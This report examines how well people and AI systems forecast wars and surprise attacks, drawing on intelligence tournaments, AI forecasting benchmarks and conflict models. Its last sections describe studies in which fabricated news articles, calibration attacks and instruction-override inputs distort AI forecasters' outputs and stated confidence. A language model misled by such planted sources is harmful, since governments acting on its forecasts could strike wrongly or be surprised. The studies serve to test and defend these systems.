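From 2010, the intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where traders used points to buy and sell shares in events. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If that share trades at 0.60 points, the implied chance of a test is about 60%. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

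In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded intelligence agency reports and posted a matching question for each on a prediction market. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average, and those from the reports by 0.416.

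The market's lead does not seem to come from having newer information, even though its questions were posted at least 13 days after the reports came out. The lead was smaller for questions posted later. When the readers made a second estimate that took recent news into account, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

For anyone thinking of acting on such forecasts, calibration matters more than which side won:

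| Forecast | Reports: events forecast | Of these, happened | Market: events forecast | Of these, happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The market put 21 events above 60%, and only 10 of them happened. For the reports it was 11 out of 29. A government that acted whenever the market passed 60% would have been wrong slightly more often than right. Only 18 of the 99 events happened at all, so someone who said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. Working from the table, the market's score comes to about 0.14 and the reports' to about 0.22. (Nobody could have known the 18% in advance, of course.)

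Stastny and Lehner turned some of the reports' vague sentences into more specific questions, which may partly explain the reports' poor accuracy. A report might warn of "widespread fighting", and the question might then require 100 deaths within a week, which is less likely. But the reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept their vague wording.

*Too soon to tell …* (Mandel, 2019) raises a stronger objection. The five readers made their own forecasts before opening each report, and those who forecast badly also attributed bad forecasts to the reports. Across the five, the correlation between the two scores was 0.98. The results may therefore reflect the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy. The readers' own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 respectively when Mandel counted each reader's answers separately. If five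 people working alone can match a market of thousands, the study is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The readers' score improved to 0.150 after they read the reports, which suggests that the reports were worth reading even if their forecasts were poor.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made from 2005 to 2011 by analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts had put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports, so Mandel and Barnes did not have to guess what they meant. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), while always giving the base rate would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared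 with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's early study.

The Canadians were also underconfident. When Mandel and Barnes applied the extremising formula with *a* = 2.2, the average gap between stated chances and outcomes fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They warn other agencies to study their own records before copying the adjustment. Pushing a 70% forecast higher would have reduced accuracy in the American reports, which overestimated most risks.

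Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, about a fifth of those with numbers. When they counted partial or unclear outcomes as something between yes and no, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), translated 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. (How other readers interpret words such as "likely" is a separate problem.)

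Canadian analysts may have scored better than American ones because their questions were easier. Tetlock and Mellers point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts were nearly perfect, with scores of 0 or 0.01, and that 96% looked less than a year ahead. Experts rated the difficulty of each forecast, but only after the event, when outcomes look more predictable. On similar time frames, the best Good Judgment teams had scores like the Canadians'. None of these studies gave two groups of professionals the same questions under the same conditions, which would be needed to determine whether the Canadian analysts are better.

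### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013 David Ignatius, a columnist for The Washington Post, wrote that the top forecasters in the tournament did about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Many people have since repeated this as a finding that superforecasters beat analysts with classified access by 30%.

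The closest published support for Ignatius's claim is a study by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the programme, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and found the project 34.7% more accurate. Ignatius could hardly have seen this result, because fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and have a commercial interest in the claim, but they concede that the study did not test superforecasters separately. The more accurate forecasts came from an algorithm applied to the responses of everyone who answered the project's surveys, mostly ordinary volunteers.

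Arb argues that the algorithm accounts for part of the gap. The project's prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Only the weighted and extremised forecasts were far ahead. Goldstein's team picked the best method after seeing the results, but this matters less than it might because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the best one.

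Markets also need a lot of trading to work well, and a classified network restricts who can trade. Market design affects accuracy too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which a market where a formula always quoted a price was more accurate than one where buyers and sellers had to find each other. Outsiders also don't know whether the analysts were trading on their own subjects, so a specialist on Somalia may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

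The 34.7% figure is good evidence for a way of combining forecasts, but it does little to show that classified information is useless. The two markets' similar results do suggest that secret access helped little on these questions, which is plausible for questions such as whether a prime minister will resign. An intercepted order could still be more useful than the forecasts of any number of clever volunteers for predicting whether an army will attack on a particular day.

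### What the agencies did with the results

Intelligence agencies made very little use of the tournaments' methods. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes. One estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the classified market, and none knew of any report that had used the tournament's methods to produce a forecast. Funding for the market ran out in 2020. When asked about the obstacles to adoption, 60% of interviewees gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as experts' fear of losing status, and 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% mentioned that the methods were hard to understand. An AI system that explains its reasoning well would therefore not remove the main obstacles. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most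 intelligence organisations still did not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, combined people with machines. IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day* slides describe a plan to let software do the routine work and direct human attention to the parts of a question where it would help most. One of the resulting systems, SAGE, let forecasters see predictions from statistical models, then averaged the human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) reports that 1,085 people used SAGE on 398 questions over eight months, and that the combination was more accurate than people without machine forecasts. The models mostly extended a series of past figures, such as prices or monthly counts of violent incidents, and such a series seldom exists for a surprise attack. Language models, which can read the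 news and answer almost any question, have entered tournaments only since about 2024.

### How little of this concerned surprise attack

Mellers and colleagues, Stastny and Lehner, and Mandel and Barnes each report accuracy for all their questions together. None says how many questions were about surprise attack or gives a separate score for them. Some forecasts did concern war, such as one Canadian analyst's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. But a single forecast shows almost nothing about accuracy, and the overall averages can't show how well anyone predicts attacks.

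The closest case Mellers and colleagues describe in detail is a question from September 2011 on whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did slightly worse on the question than untrained individuals. A single miss does not show that their forecasts were wrong, and the killing was sudden, with no government plan that a better analyst could have uncovered.

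Average scores also hide the mistakes that matter most. If one of 199 questions had been about a major war, and a forecaster had given the war a 2% chance before it broke out, the error would have added less than 0.005 to the forecaster's average score. Tetlock and Mellers say that analysts whose only error was that they "missed World War III" should not expect public acclaim.

Officials tend to ask about events that seem possible, so the base rate in a tournament is much higher than the rate of attacks across all tense months. In the American comparison, 18% of the events happened, whereas the earlier warning example assumed one attack in 1,000 months. Good calibration around 20% does not show that a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%. Good Judgment's calibration test could not detect that difference either, because it grouped forecasts into bands about 2.5 percentage points wide. Somebody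 also has to think of an attack before anyone can forecast it, and a government that asks about a particular attack on a particular date is already less likely to be surprised by it.

Because tournaments test forecasts over short horizons, they are more relevant to preemptive force than to preventive force. A few months is about the right range for judging whether troops massing on a border will attack. Accuracy at that range doesn't show how well forecasters can predict what a hostile government will do with a weapon it might have in five years, and Tetlock's early experts did badly at that longer range. Superforecasters' error fell by almost three-quarters between a question's first week and its last, but some of that drop came from there being less time left for the event to happen. If a question asks whether something will happen by Friday and it is already Wednesday, "no" is usually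 right, though an attacker could still strike on Thursday.

Nobody took military action because of a tournament forecast, so it was easy to check the forecasts against what happened. Governments that acted on such forecasts would often be unable to do this, even if they never used force. If a government reinforced its border because of a 60% forecast of an attack, and the enemy then called off the attack, scorers would rate the forecast as poor even though it had helped prevent the attack.

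The people the questions were about also had no reason to fool the forecasters. Governments lie routinely, so the volunteers had to cope with some deception, but Berlusconi gained nothing if a stranger on a website put his chances at 30% instead of 60%. A general preparing a surprise attack has a strong reason to keep the other side's forecast of an attack at 2%, and will stage exercises, spread false orders and keep diplomats talking to do so.

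## How AI forecasters have scored against people

Two ongoing tests compare AI forecasts with those of skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which AI programs compete against professional forecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the people in both tests. However, the questions range from share prices to elections, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of war.

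### How the tests work

ForecastBench issues 500 questions at a time. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the scoring code, reports that each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. On these questions, an AI system therefore starts from other forecasters' estimate.

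A language model could score well on past events by remembering what happened. ForecastBench prevents this by asking about events that have not happened yet. Lightning Rod, one of the companies that enter the test, points out that this leaves nothing to memorise.

The organisers convert the average Brier score into an index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 68.9% every time would score 68.9. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

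The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gave an event a 10% chance and it did not happen, the market's squared error was 0.01. A forecaster who said 20% had a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market.

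FutureEval makes a more direct comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten "Pros", professional forecasters whom Metaculus chooses for their past results, answered 99 questions that the bots also received. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compared the Pros as a team with the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

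For each question, the bots' score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

This rule heavily penalizes false confidence. Suppose the Pros give an attack a 10% chance and the bots give it 1%. The bots gain 9.5 points if there is no attack and lose 230 if there is one. That loss would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

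### The trend to late 2026

The table gives the bots' average score per question. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome for every 50% the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the Pros said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
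| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies an uncertainty of about six points either way. The best individual forecasters were still human, with Pros taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

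A team of all 274 bots did worse in summer than a team of the best ten, scoring −12.08 compared with −0.26. A government therefore could not improve its forecasts just by polling every model it can find.

On ForecastBench, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated that the gap equalled about a year's progress and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, early in that range, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. By October, Harford was reporting an index of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems.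 Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61.

The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final answer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that the main advantage of such systems is the amount of research they can do. For one question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks an AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour.

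AI systems also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. It has about fifty questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. In September an AI system won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With about fifty questions and many entrants, luck has a large effect on who wins, and de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. FutureEval's comparison of two teams is better evidence, because Metaculus picks the bots by their results on a separate set of questions.

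### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who stopped competing in 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions and revising their answers. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.) The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

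The objection is sound, but it largely doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the Pros are current and can confer, and their lead has still almost disappeared. Good Judgment cites a Metaculus finding that Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true until mid-2025 but out of date by spring 2026.

Good Judgment also complains that too many of the questions concern data series. AI systems are very good at looking up figures and working out base rates, and dataset questions count for half of the overall score. But in July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too. Good Judgment says some of those are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

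FutureEval's results give this objection some support. In spring 2026, the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on questions with numerical answers, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, according to Metaculus. The samples were small, but whether a state will attack is a yes-or-no question, so the overall near-tie may overstate how well the bots would forecast attacks.

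The most serious objection is that entrants see market prices. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated with those prices at 0.994, so it may have done little more than copy them. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entrants will look good by chance. About 90 of the 527 were close enough to the market that they might not really have differed from it. Two of those 90 appeared to beat it, about as many as chance alone would produce.

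The two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, so this finding casts doubt on what both scores mean but doesn't show that people are better. Others had also singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, which makes luck a less likely explanation for either result. On the 57 market questions that the superforecasters answered and that have since been settled, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

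*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a direct counterexample, a system that did significantly better than the market price on ForecastBench questions from late 2025. This was a backtest, meaning that the researcher already knew the outcomes. Murphy used questions from after the models' training and filtered out later web pages, but an audit still found a leakage rate of about 1.5%. A backtest also gives developers more chances to adjust a system until it does well. The result shows that AI systems can add information to a market price, but a live test would be stronger evidence.

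### How much depends on other people's information

Murphy also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table shows results on market questions, where the Brier Index is higher than the overall scores above.

| Information available | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI without web search or market price | 68.7 | 0.098 |
| AI with web search | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| Market price alone, without AI | 81.5 | 0.034 |
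| AI with web search and market price | 84.2 | 0.025 |
| AI with both, plus later web pages | 91.1 | 0.008 |

Without the market price, the AI system did worse than someone who just copied it. ForecastBench's own, simpler models depend on the price even more. Dominus reports that their median index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, when always answering 50% would score 50.

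A government that fears a secret attack may have no useful prediction market price. If a market exists, its traders probably know less than the government does. The most important evidence, such as an order to a missile unit, will not be on the web. The government could give an AI system classified reports, which might be much more informative than news articles, but the system's public scores would not measure how well it uses them.

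The last row also shows that leaked information about outcomes makes a system look far better than any real forecaster. A company's claim that its model "predicted" a past war is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill unless someone has checked what information the model had access to.

### Questions about war

ForecastBench takes some of its dataset questions from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a project that counts battles, riots and deaths around the world. These questions ask for the chance that a count will be above a reference value on a later date. They test whether a forecaster can tell if violence will grow where fighting is already under way, but in a peaceful country the answer is nearly always "no". Neither case is much like forecasting whether an army will cross a border for the first time.

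The tournaments include questions about particular attacks. One question in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup was whether the United States would attack Iran. But as in the earlier intelligence tournaments, a forecaster can score well on average and still forecast that question badly.

The same problem affects FutureEval's near-tie. Suppose five of the 99 questions were about war, and on those five the bots typically gave the actual outcome a third less probability than the Pros did. The bots would lose about 40 points on each of the five, but only two points on their overall average. The uncertainty in the summer result was about three times as large as that two-point loss, so the bots could be much worse or much better than people at forecasting war without a detectable effect on the overall score.

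A bot's instructions may also affect its forecasts. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". But a surprise attack breaks suddenly with the status quo, so the same advice would lower a bot's estimate of the chance of an attack when that estimate should be rising.

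Calibration near 0% and 100% is especially important for rare attacks. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes an early system that did best against a human crowd when the crowd was unsure, and tended to hedge when the crowd was nearly certain. Newer systems have improved, and Cassi has found that current language models are broadly well calibrated without correction. Yet Dominus found a similar weakness across ForecastBench's entrants in 2026. On average, they trailed the market by more when its price was near 0% or 100% than when it was near 50%. The difference was less than half as large among the best entrants.

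Developers can correct a system's probabilities using its past results, but this can introduce new errors. If a system is usually overconfident, a single correction will pull all its forecasts towards the middle, and might turn a justified 1% into 4%. A government that acted at 3% would then act on a threat that the system had originally judged correctly. Murphy found that correcting each source of questions separately worked better, because events are much rarer in some sources than in others. Nobody has a long enough record of forecasts of surprise attacks to make a separate correction for them.

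### Why continuing wars are easier to predict

Conflict researchers mostly use statistical models built to forecast conflict. One of the best-known projects is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves a government, up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

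VIEWS has also organised competitions in which teams submit forecasts before the events. The first covered Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, and teams forecast how much the number of conflict deaths would rise or fall. The organisers chose changes because earlier research had concentrated on whether a place would have any conflict, which is often easy to predict from whether it has conflict now. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues reported in *United They Stand* (2022) that a combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry.

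A model can score well by predicting that nothing will change. Suppose 30 of 150 countries have fighting this month. Next month it continues in 27 of them and breaks out in one of the 120 that were at peace. A model that predicts no change is right about 146 countries, or 97%. It identifies 27 of the 28 countries with fighting, and 90% of its predictions of fighting are correct. But it can never predict a new war, so it misses the one that broke out.

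The second competition covered July 2024 to June 2025. Teams had to give a probability for every possible number of deaths in each month, so their forecasts showed how uncertain they were. Hegre and colleagues describe the rules in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. One of the benchmarks, "conflictology", uses a country's death tolls from the previous twelve months as its forecast. This is often a reasonable guide in a long war, but it assigns zero probability to a new war in a country that has been at peace for a year.

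The main scoring rule in effect adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will more than this many people die?". If a team predicts a single number, its score is the size of its error in deaths. Predicting 800 deaths in a month when 1,000 people die is an error of 200, while predicting no deaths in a peaceful country where a new war then kills 25 people is an error of only 25. This is reasonable for an aid agency that wants to know where most people will be in danger, but the second mistake could be far worse for a government worried about being attacked.

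Outbreaks of war are hard to predict partly because there are few past cases to learn from. A war that lasts five years provides 60 months of data on continuing violence but only one month of data on how it began. There is also plenty of evidence about continuing wars, since armies are already in the field and journalists report what they do.

In "War Is in the Error Term" (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke gave a deeper reason that wars are hard to predict. Fighting harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would go should usually prefer a settlement. They are more likely to fight when one misjudges the other's strength or resolve. If an outside model could easily predict that a dispute would lead to war, the governments could often predict it too and make concessions. The wars that remain would therefore tend to depend on hidden facts. This suggests a limit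 on how well anyone can predict war from public data, though prediction is still possible because governments sometimes want war or can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

News reports can improve conflict forecasts a little for countries without recent violence, where past death tolls contain little information. Mueller and Rauh found this in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), which used software to identify the topics of more than four million newspaper articles and predicted conflict from those topics. Language models can use much more of each article than its topics, so they might improve such forecasts further, but the tournaments have not tested this on enough outbreaks to tell.

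### A forecast of one surprise attack

Suppose an AI system that is as accurate as superforecasters gives a 35% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within two weeks. Its record is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, and a better reason than most officials could give for trusting their own judgement. But few of its past questions were about attacks, so the record does not show that attacks it puts at 35% happen about 35% of the time.

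Asking the same question again might also produce a different forecast. Murphy ran the same system five times on whether a map website would adopt the name "Gulf of America", and the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With that variation, one run could put the chance of an attack at 25% and another at 45%, on either side of a 40% threshold. Averaging five independent runs would reduce the standard deviation to about nine points, but it would not remove an error common to all five, such as one caused by a false report used in all of them. A government should at least see every run, because otherwise an official could repeat the question until the system gave a convenient answer.

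The 35% may also be the wrong probability to use. A government deciding whether to strike needs to know the chance of an attack if it does not strike, but an ordinary forecast also factors in the chance that it will. Suppose the system estimates a 50% chance that the government will strike first and prevent the attack, and a 60% chance of an attack if it does not. Its forecast of an attack will be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. A government with a threshold of 40% would hold back if it relied on that forecast, even though the relevant probability, 60%, is above its threshold.

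A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually on conditional questions and thought it was still worse than the best superforecasters.

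Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. If governments usually hold back when the danger is small, attacks will be rare when they hold back, even if holding back does not make them safer. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what would have happened otherwise. This is a promising way to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision, though a system that does well in the game might still misjudge a real government.

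## Theory and experiments on manipulated forecasts

Unlike the weather, a government planning an attack can find out how others predict attacks and try to make their predictions wrong. It can hide its preparations, stage preparations for an attack it does not intend, or plant evidence that points to a third country.

Suppose a warning system is well calibrated, and 80 of the 100 situations it rated at 80% ended in an attack. An opponent learns which signs produce that rating, such as fuel convoys and field hospitals, and stages 300 harmless exercises with the same signs. The system rates those at 80% too, so only 80 of 400 such warnings, or 20%, are now correct. A government that struck after every such warning would hit 320 harmless targets instead of 20. The system would still pass any test on the old data because its software hasn't changed.

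Hiding attacks makes the low forecasts less accurate instead. Suppose the system also rated 1,000 situations at 2%, and 20 of them ended in an attack. If the opponent disguises 40 of its 80 high-rated attacks as quiet situations, the system rates 1,040 situations at 2%, and 60 of them, or about 6%, end in an attack. Few governments would act on a risk of either 2% or 6%, so all 40 disguised attacks would probably come as a surprise.

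Egypt used both methods in 1973. It held exercises near the Suez Canal so often that Israeli intelligence thought the preparations for the October attack were another exercise.

Governments have also used false incidents to justify wars. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) lists the Zinoviev letter of the 1920s, the Marco Polo Bridge incident of the 1930s and the Gulf of Tonkin incident of the 1960s as invented stories. The letter was a forgery, but the description fits the other two less well. Historians still dispute how the fighting at the bridge began. In the Gulf of Tonkin, American sailors reported a second North Vietnamese attack that never happened, apparently because they misread radar and sonar in bad weather. Such mistakes can happen without any deception by an opponent, and an AI system made one in a 2026 ship incident that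 a later section describes.

### Staying calibrated against an adversary

An opponent who controls what happens next can ruin the calibration of any forecaster who follows a fixed rule. The opponent works out the next forecast, attacks if the forecast probability of an attack is below 50%, and doesn't attack otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can escape this trap by randomising. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out a short proof in terms of a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it will rain. The proof measures calibration error as

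calibration error = Σ (n / T) × |a − d|

Here d is a forecast, n is the number of days on which the forecaster gave it, a is the share of those days on which it rained, and T is the total number of days. The sum runs over all the forecasts used. The theorem is that the forecaster has a randomised method whose expected error after N³ days is at most 1/N, whatever the rainmaker does. This guarantees an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most one point after a million. The rainmaker may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather without knowing which forecast the forecaster will draw.

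The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast. Over many days, the frequency of rain on the days given a particular forecast would come close to that forecast. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use.

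The forecaster still needs one method that works against every rainmaker, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that one exists. In a game with finitely many strategies, where both players may randomise, a player who has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent also has a single strategy that does as well against all of them. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the game finite, so the theorem applies.

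A simple case shows why randomising helps. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 45% and 55%. The opponent can't see the coin, so attacks are about equally common after both forecasts. If the opponent attacks on half the days, both forecasts are off by only five percentage points. The forecaster raises both numbers if the opponent attacks more often than that and lowers them if it attacks less often.

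Many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", according to Hart, and the paper took seven years to publish. Researchers are still reducing the number of days needed for calibration. *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) gives a method whose total error over T days grows slightly more slowly than the classical rate of T^(2/3).

The forecaster in the coin example knows nothing about the opponent's plans and does not need to know a base rate, but would pass a calibration test with a tolerance of five points. The forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. A calibration test therefore cannot prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events being forecast.

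*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart 2022) shows that calibration may account for little of a forecaster's score. Suppose an expert says 90% before events that happen 70% of the time and 10% before events that happen 30% of the time. The expert's Brier score is 0.25. A rival who knows nothing about the subject but has seen the record can replace 90% with 70% and 10% with 30%, which improves the score to 0.21. Foster and Hart prove that a rival can make such corrections as the forecasts arrive, even against an adversary. But the rival still depends on the expert to separate the more likely events from the less likely ones. A government testing an AI system should therefore give the most weight to this ability, called discrimination, because nobody can produce it by adjusting the numbers.

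The theorem offers little protection against the staged exercises. After enough of them, the system would learn to forecast 20% and would be calibrated again. But if the government acts only on forecasts of at least 40%, it would then never act on these signs, and the opponent could launch all 80 attacks under cover of the exercises. The method also needs many comparable cases with known outcomes, which governments do not have.

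### Attacks on a model's stated confidence

An opponent can also interfere with the data a system receives. Researchers have known for years that changes a person wouldn't notice in an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studied changes that leave the model's answer the same and alter only its confidence. For example, a classifier might still label a vehicle a missile launcher, but with 95% confidence instead of 55%. The attacks could make models overconfident, underconfident or erratic, and needed few queries. Existing defences, and new ones designed for these attacks, had significant limits.

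A standard accuracy test would miss such an attack even if the model's new confidence crossed a decision threshold, because the model would still give as many correct answers as before.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) calculates how bad a classifier's Brier score could become under attack. It also reports that training models on attacked examples could improve calibration. Such a guarantee is valuable, but it covers only changes to the input up to a stated size. It does not cover an opponent who parks real trucks beside a runway to mislead the model, because the photograph itself is unaltered.

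Language models usually state their confidence in words or as a percentage. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested attacks that reword a model's input and attacks that try to override its instructions. Both could seriously distort the models' stated confidence, and most of the countermeasures did not help or made matters worse. These attacks required direct access to the model's input, which is difficult to get on a classified network but much easier if the model reads the public web.

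### False documents among the sources

The best AI forecasters owe much of their success to searching the news widely, and anyone can publish something that looks like news. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how much fabricated articles change forecasts on 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. They added the articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and let small language models search it. Among forecasts that began on the opposite side of 50% from the one the attacker wanted, one false article per question moved 56% to the attacker's side. Simply rerunning the system moved about 12%.

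Five articles raised the Brier score of the most accurate search-based system from 0.18 to 0.37. Part of that increase came from adding any relevant text, since five neutral articles raised the score to 0.23. The systems were also poor forecasters to begin with, since giving every question the 15% base rate would have scored 0.13.

The most accurate system was also the easiest to mislead. It kept only the most relevant articles, and an article written to answer the question looks highly relevant. About 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten in a less selective system. The same articles shifted forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website.

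A single false article can fool even strong models. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five recent models from leading companies and rebuilt two of the top systems on ForecastBench from their published descriptions. When they gave one false article directly to a model that searched only once, the article reversed 82% of the forecasts that contradicted it on share prices and 74% on prediction-market questions. On the market questions, the false article changed 52% of forecasts from yes to no or the reverse, while a genuine article in the same position changed 17%, so the false claim mattered more than the extra reading.

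Their political questions are the closest to questions about war:

| System | Reversed when given the article | Searches that found the article | Reversed when searching for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system (rebuilt) | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The two larger systems read many articles, so they give less weight to any one of them, but they nearly always find the false article. The real systems may find it less often because they search the whole web, whereas the rebuilt ones searched a few thousand passages.

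The AIA Forecaster has a supervising model that reviews the work of ten others. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor's output included a note that the evidence for the event was a single report or that other coverage didn't mention it. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten forecasts only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A person who read those notes would have good reason to distrust the forecast.

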